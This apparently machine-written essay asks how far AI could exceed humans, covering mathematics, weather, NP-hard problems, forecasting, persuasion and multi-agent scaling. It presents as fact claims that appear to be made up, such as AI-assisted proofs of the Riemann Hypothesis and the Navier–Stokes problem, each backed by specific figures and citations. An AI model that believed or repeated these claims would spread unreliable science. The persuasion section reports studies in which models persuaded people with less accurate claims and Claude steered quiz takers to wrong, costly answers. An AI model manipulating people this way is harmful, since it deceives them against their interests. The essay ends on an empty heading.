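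In October 2026 Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li set a record by finding an elliptic curve of rank at least 32. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the curve's 32 independent points. theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces searches for such curves to a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006.

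Three steps in a few months is much faster than one in 18 years. But rank is a count that starts at zero, so the increase can be measured as a percentage, and it was only about 10%. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, so the record could be close to the maximum or far from it. The example shows that a very large increase in the speed of research can produce a small increase in the quantity researchers want to raise.

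### Search and insight

One explanation for these successes is that AI systems search more than people can. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture because they believed it. The model kept extending existing techniques to try to disprove it. Marcus recounts in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's work, credited superhuman patience combined with knowledge of a vast range of methods.

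The Navier–Stokes proof also fits this description. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by adding an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Their method needed a force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize rules, and the AI systems supplied the missing step. OpenAI's staff also gave the agents the solution to a related problem and passed useful ideas between groups.

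But a large search can't succeed without good judgment about where to look. If a proof has 100 steps and each has ten plausible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths to try, and 130 billion tokens would cover practically none of them. Some of the results also took little computing. In August an OpenAI model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi). For the October release, OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published results on 372 families of them. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) puts the average at three hours of computing per solution found.

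The Riemann proof is the best evidence of insight. Alpöge, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that he took ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof adapts an argument that works for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That argument depends on counting repeated roots, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The two used ideas from the simplified setting to try to imitate that counting with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

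Mathematicians disagree about how much was new. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but at first glance he thought the full proof was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao said mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the approach to strip-mining. His complaint is mainly about what people have gained so far, and the 17 million lines may contain deep ideas that nobody has found yet.

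Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University read OpenAI's long matrix paper and noticed that an intermediate step addressed a question, open since the early 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to detect duplicates in a list. OpenAI had not announced it, and Zamir could not tell whether anyone at the company had noticed, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

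Researchers can separate the effects of training and search more cleanly in Go, because they can switch the search off. When AlphaGo Zero's network chose moves without looking ahead, it had a rating of 3,055, about as strong as a professional and close to the program that beat Europe's professional champion in 2015. Search added more than 2,100 points, raising the rating to 5,185. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for mathematics, but the 2026 results also seem to need both training and search.

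### The "no human ceiling" argument

In April 2025, before any of these mathematical results, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that AI would not stop improving when it matched the most capable people. They made three claims:

1. Machines already outperform people at several well-defined tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
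3. There is no principled reason for progress to stop at the human level. Shah and colleagues looked for one and found none, and they noted that superhuman programs often work very differently from people.

The first claim was already secure, and recent results in mathematics make it much stronger. In 2025 nearly all the superhuman examples were specialised programs, while general models were still well below experts at many tasks, so the argument had to assume that general models would become superhuman too. This has now happened in mathematics, where language models that also write essays and computer programs have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

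The third claim rests on a failure to find a counterargument, which is weaker than a proof. Games and mathematics provide exceptions to one possible counterargument, that language models can't become better than the people whose writing they learn from. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, and a model can learn from its own attempts at a problem if a program can check the answer. Where no program can do that, developers depend on human examples and human judges, so human ability may still limit progress in practice.

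This also makes the second claim the least certain of the three. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR's November tests, in which models did much worse on work that needed judgment, are consistent with this. The evidence so far supports the claim that superhuman ability is spreading across fields with quick, reliable checks, but it doesn't yet show how far that ability extends beyond them.

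Even if all three claims are true, they imply only that the human level is not a barrier, and leave open how far above it the next barrier lies. Chess programs' improvement didn't slow when they passed the best human, but perfect play may be only a few dozen rating points above the best engine.

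## Tasks where more intelligence may add little

A task's headroom is the distance between the best human performance on it and the best performance possible. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, gave two reasons why headroom can be small. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others, like calling a fair coin toss, are so hard that no intelligence could do them well. Heninger and Johnson thought many tasks have plenty of headroom, but that one can sometimes prove there is little.

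Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a much broader claim in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that there are few real-world cognitive tasks on which AI can "blow past human performance" as it did in chess. In many other fields, they think, trained people are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal by a group that expects very fast progress, quotes the two predictions that make this claim testable:

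- AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

### Weather

The weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, then

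error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some largest tolerable size. Solving for the time this takes gives

useful range = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Halving the starting error therefore adds d days to the forecast, however good the forecast already is. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues ran very detailed simulations and found that a tenfold cut in the starting error would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. That implies the error doubles about every day and a half. By the formula, measurements a hundred times as accurate would add ten days, and measurements a billion times as accurate would add only 45.

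Even that is too optimistic, because the smallest errors grow fastest. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the position of a single cloud double within hours or less, then spread to larger weather systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days to a forecast and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never exceeds ten days, no matter how good the instruments are. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that chaos can amplify it to a visible scale surprisingly quickly.

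Heninger and Johnson say that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than historical averages for the same place. Zhang and colleagues also put the practical limit at around 10 days. Their extra five days would extend it to about two weeks, where most meteorologists have long put the theoretical limit.

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, have improved on older methods within the two-week limit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into service in February 2025 and reported that it beat the centre's physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures. If errors double every day and a half, a 20% smaller error extends the forecast by about 12 hours. That November, Google released WeatherNext 2, which beat Google's previous model on 99.9% of the combinations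 of weather variable and forecast length it tested, out to 15 days. These models also run in minutes on a single chip. AI has made forecasts somewhat more accurate, with much less computing, but it hasn't clearly moved the two-week limit.

One experiment suggests that the limit might be further off. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have given an AI model its best forecasts for 2020. They cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. However, they needed to know the later weather to find those starting conditions, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. AI weather models may also make the weather seem more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one such model failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors. Even a limit of a month would be only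 about three times the range of today's forecasts.

Chaos rules out some predictions but not all useful knowledge. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In messier systems, though, the statistics change unpredictably. A planner can also get good results without a forecast, for example by hiring a tent in case it rains on a wedding day.

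### Hard computations

Exponential growth limits calculation as well as prediction. Bengio doubted that AI could become wildly more intelligent than people, and by "exponential wall" he meant NP-hardness. For one group of NP-hard problems, called NP-complete, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A standard example is 3SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold.

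Trying every combination of n binary variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. A computer that can do this for 50 variables could handle only about 80 if it were a billion times as fast, because a billion is about 2³⁰. The same arithmetic applies to weather forecasting, where a billionfold improvement also amounts to about thirty doublings.

The AI-generated algorithms that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October barely moved this wall. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new exponent, in place of n, as

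n × log log n / √(log n)

up to a constant factor. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, this is about 0.97 × n, so the exponent would shrink by 3% even if the constant were 1. Brunner and colleagues propose that computer scientists rely instead on an older conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that the exponent can't fall to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other fixed power below 1. They show that many results based on the disproved hypothesis survive under the older one with only slight changes.

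The new algorithms are also useless in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a puzzle must be before the proved speed of Anthropic's method beats that of the best older methods. A puzzle with as many conditions as variables would need about 2^33,858 conditions. With improvements, Majdoddin lowered this to 2^420, or roughly 10^126, which is still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

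But NP-hardness and the Satisfiability Hypothesis are about the worst case. Even if no method can be fast on every puzzle, which nobody has proved, the puzzles people need to solve usually have structure that a program can exploit. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables.

A nearly perfect answer is also often good enough. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is NP-hard, yet researchers using computers have found a tour of 1,904,711 towns around the world that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest possible. The exact shortest tour is still unknown, but even a superintelligence could not shorten this one by more than about 0.05%.

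For other problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. In a 3SAT puzzle, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average, since each condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of its three variables. Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths on every solvable puzzle unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But even a perfect solution satisfies only about 14% more conditions than random settings do on average.

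Nobody knows the best possible guarantee for many other problems. If the unique games conjecture is true, fairly simple methods are already the best available for a large group of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity*, rumours of an AI proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own in October 2026.

Bengio's wall is therefore a serious obstacle where only an exact answer will do. Someone guessing a secret key gains nothing by getting most of it right. The wall matters much less in planning, design and scheduling. People face it too, so we can't use it to predict how far apart people and machines will be on problems that both can attempt.

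### World events

Forecasters of elections and wars give probabilities, and the usual way to grade them is the Brier score. This is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, then on average

score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster scores 0.24 on average, and someone who says 50% scores 0.25, so perfect skill reduces the error by only 4%. If the candidate's chance is 95%, the perfect forecaster's average score falls below 0.05, and skill makes a large difference.

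The "true chance" also depends on what the forecaster knows. A race that looks like 60–40 from the published polls might look like 95–5 to someone with much better polling. So error that is irreducible with one set of information can fall as forecasters gather more, up to the point where nobody could know more in advance.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test of AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

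They did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

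The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute says its results fit parity between humans and AI better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that a fixed human score is not equivalent to a live competitor. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the forecasters with the market prices. ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a forecaster could simply copy it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The table gives difficulty-adjusted scores on market questions, with an index on which 100 is perfect.

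| Forecaster | Brier score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.25 | 50 |
| Ten-day-old market price, copied | 0.085 | 70.9 |
| Market price on the due date | 0.077 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 0.060 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's AI system | 0.055 | 76.6 |
| Knowing every outcome in advance | 0 | 100 |

On this index, no machine can score more than 1.32 times the superforecasters' score. The real limit must be lower, because some of the remaining error is irreducible, but nobody can measure how much. Forecasters find out that they overestimated the irreducible error only when somebody beats the record.

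On 5 September, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, are harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse than the top superforecasters at these questions, though they are waiting for a proper test.

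Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction therefore looks doubtful but is not yet clearly wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 reply to their essay, already called it falsified. AI then trailed the superforecasters by about 20%, and the reply cited a projection of parity by mid-2027. AI reached parity within two months. But a lead of one index point over a two-year-old human score is hardly "blowing past" people, and the lead might disappear in a new round with superforecasters using today's tools.

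The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible and that forecasting has less room for improvement than most fields, but it sees no reason why the limit for AI should be exactly where people are now. The record for forecasting has risen before, and at each stage someone could have mistaken it for the limit. In 1980 the best known forecasters were professional pundits. Later research identified superforecasters, who outperformed them, and then websites began to weight and combine many people's forecasts.

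Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which political events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. A fivefold gain in range would be astonishing in weather forecasting, so chaos probably doesn't limit political forecasting in the same way, at least over months.

AI forecasters can improve further by reading far more than a person can, but reading helps only with facts that someone has published, and many events depend on decisions that nobody has yet made. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) says that a model can do a week's research in half an hour. Its writer was sceptical of AI forecasters a year earlier and now works with one of the companies that make them. For one question, that company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It still fails to open some web pages,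 which should be easy to fix.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of those who had discussed it with a model to those of a control group.

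Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Kobi Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models can be trained to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones.

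When the researchers combined all the methods that worked, the model shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

If the trend for compute continued at 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a billionfold increase would add about 14 points, which is less than the best existing setup already achieves. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and the scale limits how much change can be measured, since someone who starts at 70 can move up by only 30. Still, it is hard to see how a machine could be a thousand times as persuasive as a person on this measure.

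These experiments didn't compare models with skilled human persuaders, so they can't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is right. Two other studies from 2025 come closer to testing it. Francesco Salvi and colleagues arranged debates among 900 people and found that GPT-4, when it had some personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where one side did better. *AI is not normal technology* counts this result against Narayanan and Kapoor. But the human debaters were ordinary volunteers, and nobody tried to make their opponents act against their own interests.

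Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested that more directly. They paid people to steer others towards particular answers in a quiz, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same. Claude succeeded 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9%. Claude was also better at steering people towards wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money. The stakes were small and the persuaders weren't professionals, so a top salesperson might have done as well as Claude. The prediction looks weaker than it did in early 2025, but Claude's measured lead is only a few percentage points.

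Heninger and Johnson suggest that persuasion might have a low ceiling because the brain may be chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is an open question. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how someone would respond to a given argument, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. But a persuader seldom needs precise control. An advertiser can choose a slogan that works on 6% of viewers over one that works on 5% without predicting how any one viewer will respond.

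### Small advantages in contests

So far, the data on forecasting and persuasion fit the modest gaps Narayanan and Kapoor describe better than a gap of a thousand or a billion times. It is less clear whether those two tasks are typical. *AI is not normal technology* gives protein structure as a counterexample. Prediction methods had stalled at an accuracy of about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Mathematics has since become another counterexample. In both fields, people could easily have mistaken their own best efforts for the limit. Nobody has estimated how much room for improvement remains in each economically important task, so the claim that "relatively few" have a lot of room and the opposite claim are both guesses.

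Critics also argue that small intellectual advantages can produce large practical ones and compound quickly. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports this argument with the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate the peoples of the Americas without having different brains. But the Spanish also benefited from smallpox and large armies of local allies, so their success wasn't due to intellectual advantages alone.

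Betting shows the mechanism more clearly. Suppose a forecaster wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of their money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9, so after 1,000 bets, 550 of them won, the total has grown by a factor of

1.1⁵⁵⁰ × 0.9⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 150

A forecaster who bets the same way but wins exactly half the time loses more than 99% of their money, while one who wins 55% of the time makes a fortune. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasting leaves little room to improve on humans, a machine with a small lead could still take most of the winnings.

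Something like this has happened on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times as much, in seven months. Luck surely played a part, since this was the sixth-best return in the market's history and most people's results never make the news. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, reported a more ordinary 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

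Compounding of this kind requires an opponent who keeps losing. A weather forecaster has no such opponent, and a trader's gains stop compounding when rivals get the same software. Large bets also move the price against the bettor. The Preseen developer's money doubled about every two weeks. At that rate it would exceed twice the world's annual economic output within another year, but a prediction market can pay out only what other traders put in.

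## What speed and large numbers of copies add

A company could run a billion copies of a program, or in principle run one mind a billion times as fast as a person thinks. Both quantities can be measured without a scale of intelligence, but it is much harder to work out what the extra copies or speed would achieve.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a mind could surpass people. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, summarises them like this:

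- A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom illustrates quality of intelligence with animals, which can't learn what people learn, however intensive their training. Presumably neither a million chimpanzees nor one chimpanzee with a million times as long to think would ever invent algebra.

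For purely mental work, speed is at least as useful as numbers. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast can do the work of a thousand colleagues by doing each one's share in turn, but a thousand colleagues can't always match the fast mind, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

### How fast and how many

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that existing hardware could run a human-style mind 10,000 times as fast as a brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a chip could do it a million times a second, which is 10,000 times as fast as the neuron. The website adds that physics may allow minds to run millions or billions of times as fast as a human's.

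Today's models are nowhere near that. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each averaged about 41 tokens a second, or roughly 30 words, which is around 12 times as fast as a person talks.

Speed is only one of the advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues expect to grow with more computing power. The others are:

- Copying. Engineers can duplicate a program together with everything it has learned, then pause, restore or delete the copies as demand changes.
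- Shared learning. Copies can store and replay one another's experiences. Identical copies can even pool the adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers, while people have to teach each other through words and demonstrations.
- Memory. Models have already memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- Input and output. A model can read several books in seconds.
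- Moving between machines. The same program can run on a faster computer, or on many different computers at once.

Copying matters most for collective superintelligence. Training each new surgeon takes more than a decade, whereas a second copy of a trained model needs only the computing power to run it.

A collective of millions of instances could count as one superintelligence under Genewein and colleagues' standard, which is to beat tens of thousands of experts at a ten-year problem in about a tenth of the time. They also considered a higher standard, under which a large group of people working with the system would achieve no more than the system alone.

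Hours of work are no longer the main obstacle. If 30,000 experts each worked 2,000 hours a year for ten years, they would work 600 million hours in total. A copy that never stops and thinks ten times as fast as a person does 87,600 hours' worth of human work in a year. About 7,000 copies could do the whole job in one year, fewer than OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes. This assumes that every copy is as good as an expert, that no work has to wait, and that adding copies never wastes effort.

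### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Engineers now express this as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can go faster, and s is how many times faster it goes. Suppose a project takes ten years, and 1% of that time, about five weeks, consists of waiting for experiments or construction. If AI does everything else a billion times as fast, the speedup is

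1 / (0.01 + 0.99/10⁹) ≈ 100

The time spent thinking falls from almost ten years to a third of a second, but the project still takes five weeks. Making the thinking only 100 times as fast would speed up the project 50-fold. Making it another ten million times faster would only double that speedup, to 100-fold.

| Share of the time that must wait | Largest possible speedup | Shortest time for a ten-year project |
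|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 5 years |
| 10% | 10× | 1 year |
| 1% | 100× | 5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1,000× | 4 days |
| 0.0000001% | 1 billion× | 0.3 seconds |

By the same formula, a system can finish a project ten times as fast as DeepMind's hypothetical experts only if unavoidable waits take up less than a tenth of the experts' time. Genewein and colleagues accept that physical work will slow AI down. Even purely digital researchers would have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments, and manufacturing better chips takes time no matter how quickly someone designs them.

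However, a clever planner can reduce the amount of waiting, which the law treats as fixed. If each test of a new material takes a month, testing a thousand materials one after another takes 83 years, but a thousand laboratories could test them all in a month. Simulations can replace some experiments, and better judgment can make others unnecessary. The savings depend on the field, since a wheat plant still takes months to ripen. Extra laboratories also take time to build.

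Amdahl's law limits only how soon a given job can finish. In 1988 another computer engineer, John Gustafson, argued that people with faster computers usually take on bigger jobs rather than finish the old ones sooner. During those five weeks of waiting, the AI in the example could do about ten million times as much thinking as the original team did in ten years. The extra thinking may or may not improve the result.

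### One model, many attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each attempt the same problem alone and keep the best answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe the expected result with a formula. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts should score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

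The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. By a more exact calculation, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a billion is about 6.1 above. Making ten million times as many attempts therefore multiplies the gain by less than 2.5.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, formalising proofs and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent had 12 hours and could check its score as it went. Fifty agents, each working alone, achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that a hundred did.

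The same process looks far more impressive in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proved that making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points. Suppose one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, all equally likely to be the best. The odds that the first side has the best attempt are then n to m. A billion attempts against one give odds of a billion to one, or a lead of 3,600 points.

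So a system can become "a billion times as strong", in an exact sense, without any single attempt getting better. The best answer might still be only slightly better than an ordinary one. Using copies this way also requires a reliable way to recognise the best answer. Proof checkers provide this in mathematics, but many fields have no equivalent.

Running one agent faster gives it more thinking time before a deadline, but current agents make poor use of that time. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

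Liu and colleagues gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. Several agents at first gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, but all had fallen below that rate by the end. Once an agent fell below that rate, starting again from scratch was a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing puzzle, splitting the 100 million tokens among three sessions worked better than using one long session or ten short ones.

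In records from a programming contest, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the AI agents, which levelled off within a day. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the contestants were still learning about the problem. If they are right, running a present-day agent a thousand times as fast would mostly make it reach its plateau sooner, while the same speedup might give a human expert a huge advantage. A model that kept learning as it worked could overcome this weakness of today's agents.

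### Agents that work together

Agents can also share what they find. Wang and colleagues put agents into teams of ten, with a forum for posting notes, and kept the best team's result. With 100 agents in total, these teams scored 27% higher on average than agents working alone. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best lone agent.

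Ten small teams also beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The big team scored lower on all four tasks with 100 agents than with 64. On two of them, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

Running more copies can make up for some lack of quality, though. At equal cost, eight teams of the small model scored 52.0 on the proof task, while five copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, scored 47.9. The small model's teams won such comparisons on four of eight tasks.

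One reason large teams disappoint is that copies tend to think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how many independent agents a team is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.01, a hundred agents are worth about 50 independent ones, and a billion are worth only 100. Adding agents helps without limit only if ρ falls as their number grows.

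In experiments with small models, 30 copies that debated multiple-choice questions gave answers about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. On arithmetic problems, the figure was 1.8 when the copies debated and about 6 when they revised their answers without seeing one another's. Low variety does no harm when all the copies are right, but extra copies can't correct a mistake they all share.

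Groups of AI agents perform better when they mix different models. According to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two different agents matched or beat 16 identical ones. A company may therefore have to make a billion copies differ from one another to benefit from having so many.

The type of work matters even more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by as much as 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent could already solve more than 45% of the problems.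 That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in results.

A Stanford study, described in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, likewise found that a single agent usually did at least as well as a team with the same compute. Teams lose information each time one agent hands work to another. Teams did better when their source text was badly corrupted, because dividing it up made it easier to filter out the noise.

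Communication also takes more computation as groups grow. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 10,000 form about 50 million, and a billion form 5 × 10¹⁷. In the experiments from *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose and then fell. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents increased the total output of most models but cut the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.8% to 73.2%.

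Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes an informal test in which 50 agents were supposed to build a civilisation in the video game within three hours. Four of them spent 11 minutes choosing who would fertilise a single block of wheat.

A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but researchers disagree about whether it improves the work. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a central agent checked their work. Wang and colleagues found that adding a manager made their teams perform worse. A checker is probably most useful when mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed, and Wang's agents could already check their own scores.

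### The teams behind recent results

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used 64 agents to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a roughly 50-year-old problem about networks, in just under an hour. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort.

OpenAI used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours to show that an idealised fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity. The Navier–Stokes proof took roughly 180 times as many agent-hours. OpenAI has not published a comparison with smaller teams of agents, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a thousand agents would have been enough for the Navier–Stokes proof.

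The large group's agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they produced. If they all ran throughout, each sent a message about every 20 minutes. This suggests that they spent most of their effort working separately, as scientists in the same field do, and avoided much of the overhead of constant discussion.

Large groups of agents can also work on software projects. Simon Willison describes an experiment in which about 2,000 agents worked at once on a web browser and saved nearly 30,000 sets of changes to its code. Planning agents divided up the work, and others carried it out. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, suspects that such groups succeed more because each agent has to keep track of only its own part of the project than because the agents work in parallel.

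Working in parallel saves time but often wastes computing power. In programming tests from *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model that repeatedly revised one answer scored about 0.49 with 160,000 tokens, while separate attempts scored about 0.45. Combining many attempts with repeated revision eventually gave the best results. But parallel agents can be more efficient for independent subtasks, according to Epoch AI, because an agent on its fifth subtask doesn't have to keep the text of the previous four in memory.

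### Large human teams

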